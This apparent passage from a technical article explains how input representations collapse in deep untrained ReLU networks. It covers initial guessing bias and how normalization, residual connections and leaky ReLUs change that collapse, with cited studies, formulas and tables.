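Small angles make training harder even if the network can represent a good solution. Suppose two inputs have different labels, and their last hidden representations are unit vectors at angle θ. The output weight vector needs a length of at least 1/sin(θ/2) to give them outputs of 1 and −1, which is 1.4 at a right angle and 23 at 5 degrees. When the angle is small, training has to enlarge the output weights a great deal or change earlier layers to move the representations apart.

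Jakub and Nica compared 45 fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used their finite-width formula to predict the angle that two orthogonal inputs would form at the last layer of each untrained network. They then trained each network ten times with Adam, for one epoch each time. Networks with small predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy. Jakub and Nica suggest using the prediction to discard unpromising designs before training.

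Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance*, list the accuracies. The five deepest networks are below, with angles estimated from the small-angle formula for narrow layers:

| Hidden layers × width | Angle before training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 × 40 | about 7° | 75.3% | 58.6% |
| 35 × 75 | about 9° | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| 40 × 50 | about 6° | 52.2% | 51.3% |
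| 40 × 75 | about 8° | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| 50 × 50 | about 5° | 24.2% | 22.0% |

Many of the other networks exceeded 90 percent on MNIST. Among these five, accuracy is more closely related to depth than to the angle. At the same depth, the wider network has the larger angle but is not clearly more accurate, and the differences in accuracy are well within the variation between runs.

One epoch on MNIST is 600 updates at the batch size used. A network with 24 percent accuracy at that point has not fitted the training data. With more training it might fit the data and generalize either well or poorly. A bias toward some of the functions that fit the data can be observed only after a network has fitted the data, so this experiment cannot distinguish such a bias from slow optimization. Guess and check avoids this problem because it keeps only networks that fit the data.

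Training accuracy helps to distinguish poor generalization from failed optimization. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, ResNet-9 trained using SGD with batches of 16 and the largest weight scale reached 99.1 percent accuracy on the training images but only 65.4 percent on the test images, so it generalized poorly. Under the same conditions, the 110-layer ResNet-110 reached only 76.0 percent on the training images, so optimization had failed.

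### Starting with one answer for almost everything

Francazi and colleagues measure Initial Guessing Bias, the tendency of untrained networks to put most inputs in one class, by a ratio, γ. This is the variance of an output unit's average value across random networks, divided by the variance of its value across inputs within one network. For a wide network without bias terms on random data, the angle θ_L between two typical inputs determines this ratio:

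γ = cos θ_L / (1 − cos θ_L)

Typical inputs are orthogonal, so the angle rule gives a γ of 0.47 after one ReLU layer, 6.8 after ten and about 280 after a hundred. With linear units, γ stays at zero at any depth.

The imbalance limits accuracy until training removes it. With two equally common classes, a network that puts 90 percent of the inputs in one class can classify at most 60 percent of them correctly. Francazi and colleagues trained an MLP-mixer, an image network built from fully connected layers, to separate cats from dogs. They varied γ by shifting the input values, without changing the architecture. Networks that started with a higher γ took longer to balance their predictions, and accuracy improved as the imbalance faded.

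In a follow-up, *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues sorted untrained networks by their initial predictions and then trained them on balanced data. Networks that initially favored one class remained more accurate on that class throughout early training. A learning rate chosen from the first few epochs may therefore suit only the favored class. The paper also describes a finding by Bassi and colleagues (2026) that the imbalance disappears early in training in some networks without normalization at the edge of chaos.

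The loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes, can affect how quickly the initial imbalance disappears. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, examined two loss functions designed to tolerate wrong labels. Both can fail to guide training when the network starts with a strong imbalance.

### What normalization does to the angle rule

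Batch normalization subtracts each unit's average over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation over the batch. Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, calculated its effect on wide networks with He scaling and large batches. For typical inputs, which start out orthogonal, the calculation runs as follows:

- After one ReLU layer, the next weighted sums for two inputs have correlation 1/π, or 0.32.
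- If a sum's variance is 1, then 0.32 of it comes from the unit's average over all inputs and 0.68 from differences between inputs.
- Batch normalization subtracts the average, which leaves a standard deviation of √0.68, or 0.826.
- Dividing by 0.826 multiplies the remaining differences by 1.21.

The correlation between typical inputs therefore returns to 0 in every layer. All other pairs follow the earlier rule for ReLU layers with their positive average removed, so a small angle between them grows by a factor of 1.21 per layer.

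In a plain network, batch normalization replaces the collapse with exploding gradients. The gradients grow by the same factor at each layer during backpropagation, becoming about 14,000 times larger over 50 layers. Luther and Seung simulated networks with 50 layers of 3,000 units and found that the logarithm of the squared gradient changed by 0.381 per layer, compared with a predicted 0.383.

They also trained convolutional networks whose initial weights and biases kept each unit's average over the inputs at zero. These networks learned faster than ones whose initial weights preserved only the total variance.

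The effect of layer normalization also depends on whether it comes before or after the ReLU. It works on one input at a time, subtracting the average over the units of a layer and dividing by their standard deviation. Before the ReLU, that average is close to zero in a wide layer, so normalization changes the length of a representation but not its direction, and the angles shrink as usual. After the ReLU, the average is positive, and subtracting it makes the angles follow the same rule as with batch normalization. On {−1,1}^7, four layers normalized after the ReLU give an average sensitivity of 2.5, twice the 1.25 of an ordinary ReLU network. With more layers, the sensitivity approaches 3.5, the value for a uniformly random function.

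In 2025 Francazi and colleagues proved corresponding results for the share of inputs that an untrained network assigns to each class. Both layer and batch normalization make these initial predictions balanced if they come after the ReLU. If they come before it, the imbalance keeps growing with depth under layer normalization but stays at the level of a shallow network under batch normalization. When the researchers moved batch normalization after the ReLU in a ResNet-9, the network learned CIFAR-10 faster and lost its initial imbalance sooner.

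### Residual connections and reshaped activations

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so part of the representation passes through unchanged. Suppose the block computes a random ReLU layer followed by another set of random weights, and its output has α² times the variance of its input. The new weights are independent of the input, so the covariances add. For inputs of equal length, this gives

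cos θ′ = [cos θ + α²R(θ)] / (1 + α²) = cos θ + [α² / (1 + α²)] · D

where R(θ) is the cosine after a plain ReLU layer and D is the increase from cos θ to R(θ). With α = 1, each block has half the effect of a plain layer. This slows the collapse without preventing it, since the angle still falls as 6π/L. If α² shrinks as 1/L, however, all L blocks together have about the effect of one plain layer, no matter how deep the network is. (The original ResNets apply another ReLU after the addition, which this rule leaves out.)

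Changing the activation function has a similar effect. Jakub and Nica credit Martens and colleagues (2021) with the idea of reshaping activation functions to prevent the collapse. According to them, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that leaky ReLUs can keep the angle away from zero if their shape depends on the network's depth. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a slope a instead of setting them to zero. Splitting it into a linear part and an absolute value gives the rule

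cos θ′ = cos θ + [(1 − a)² / (1 + a²)] · D

A leaky ReLU with slope a = 0.01 for negative inputs keeps 98 percent of the plain ReLU's contribution to the collapse. Setting a = 1 − 1/√L in a network of L layers makes each unit more nearly linear as depth grows, so all L layers together contribute about half as much as one plain ReLU layer.

The table applies these rules to 100 wide layers or blocks without bias terms:

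| Design | Orthogonal inputs, start 90° | Neighbors in {−1,1}^7, start 44° |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 5° | 5° |
| Residual, α = 1 | 9° | 8° |
| Residual, α² = 1/100 | 75° | 41° |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 0.9 | 81° | 42° |
| Layer normalization after each ReLU | 90° | 90° |

Layer normalization after each ReLU prevents the network from collapsing to a constant function, but it makes all inputs equally far apart, so it loses information about which inputs are similar. Residual connections with small α and nearly linear activations preserve that information.

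Luther and Seung examined an untrained UNet, an image network with 23 convolutional layers. The average of the units' sums grew relative to their variation across images up to about layer 12, as in a plain ReLU network. The ratio then fell considerably, which they attribute mainly to skip connections that carry earlier representations directly to later layers.

### From plain networks to current models

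Many large language models combine both components by normalizing a block's input and then adding the block's output to the unnormalized representation. If that representation starts with variance 1 and every block adds 1, block l contributes 1/(l + 1) of the new variance, and the cosine increases by D/(l + 1). Summed over 100 blocks, these increases have the effect of about four plain layers, and over 1,000 blocks, of about six and a half. An initially orthogonal pair is still about 50 degrees apart after 100 blocks.

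Normalization before the ReLU does not change the angles in a plain network, but here it keeps later blocks from adding as much as earlier ones. The 3π/L law and the estimated share of constant functions therefore do not apply to such models. The calculation also covers only fully connected blocks, so the angle rule does not describe the attention layers in transformers, which mix information from different positions in a text.

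The rate of collapse may differ between these designs, but in all of them the collapse depends on how much of a shared component each block adds and how much of the earlier representation remains. Francazi and colleagues found imbalances in untrained ResNets, MLP-mixers and vision transformers, so these designs do not always remove the effect.

Plain layers can also introduce the imbalance into a network that has already been trained. Developers often adapt such a network to a new task by replacing its last layers with untrained ones. When Francazi and colleagues attached untrained fully connected layers to EfficientNetV2, a pretrained image network, its initial predictions favored one class, and more strongly when they added more layers.
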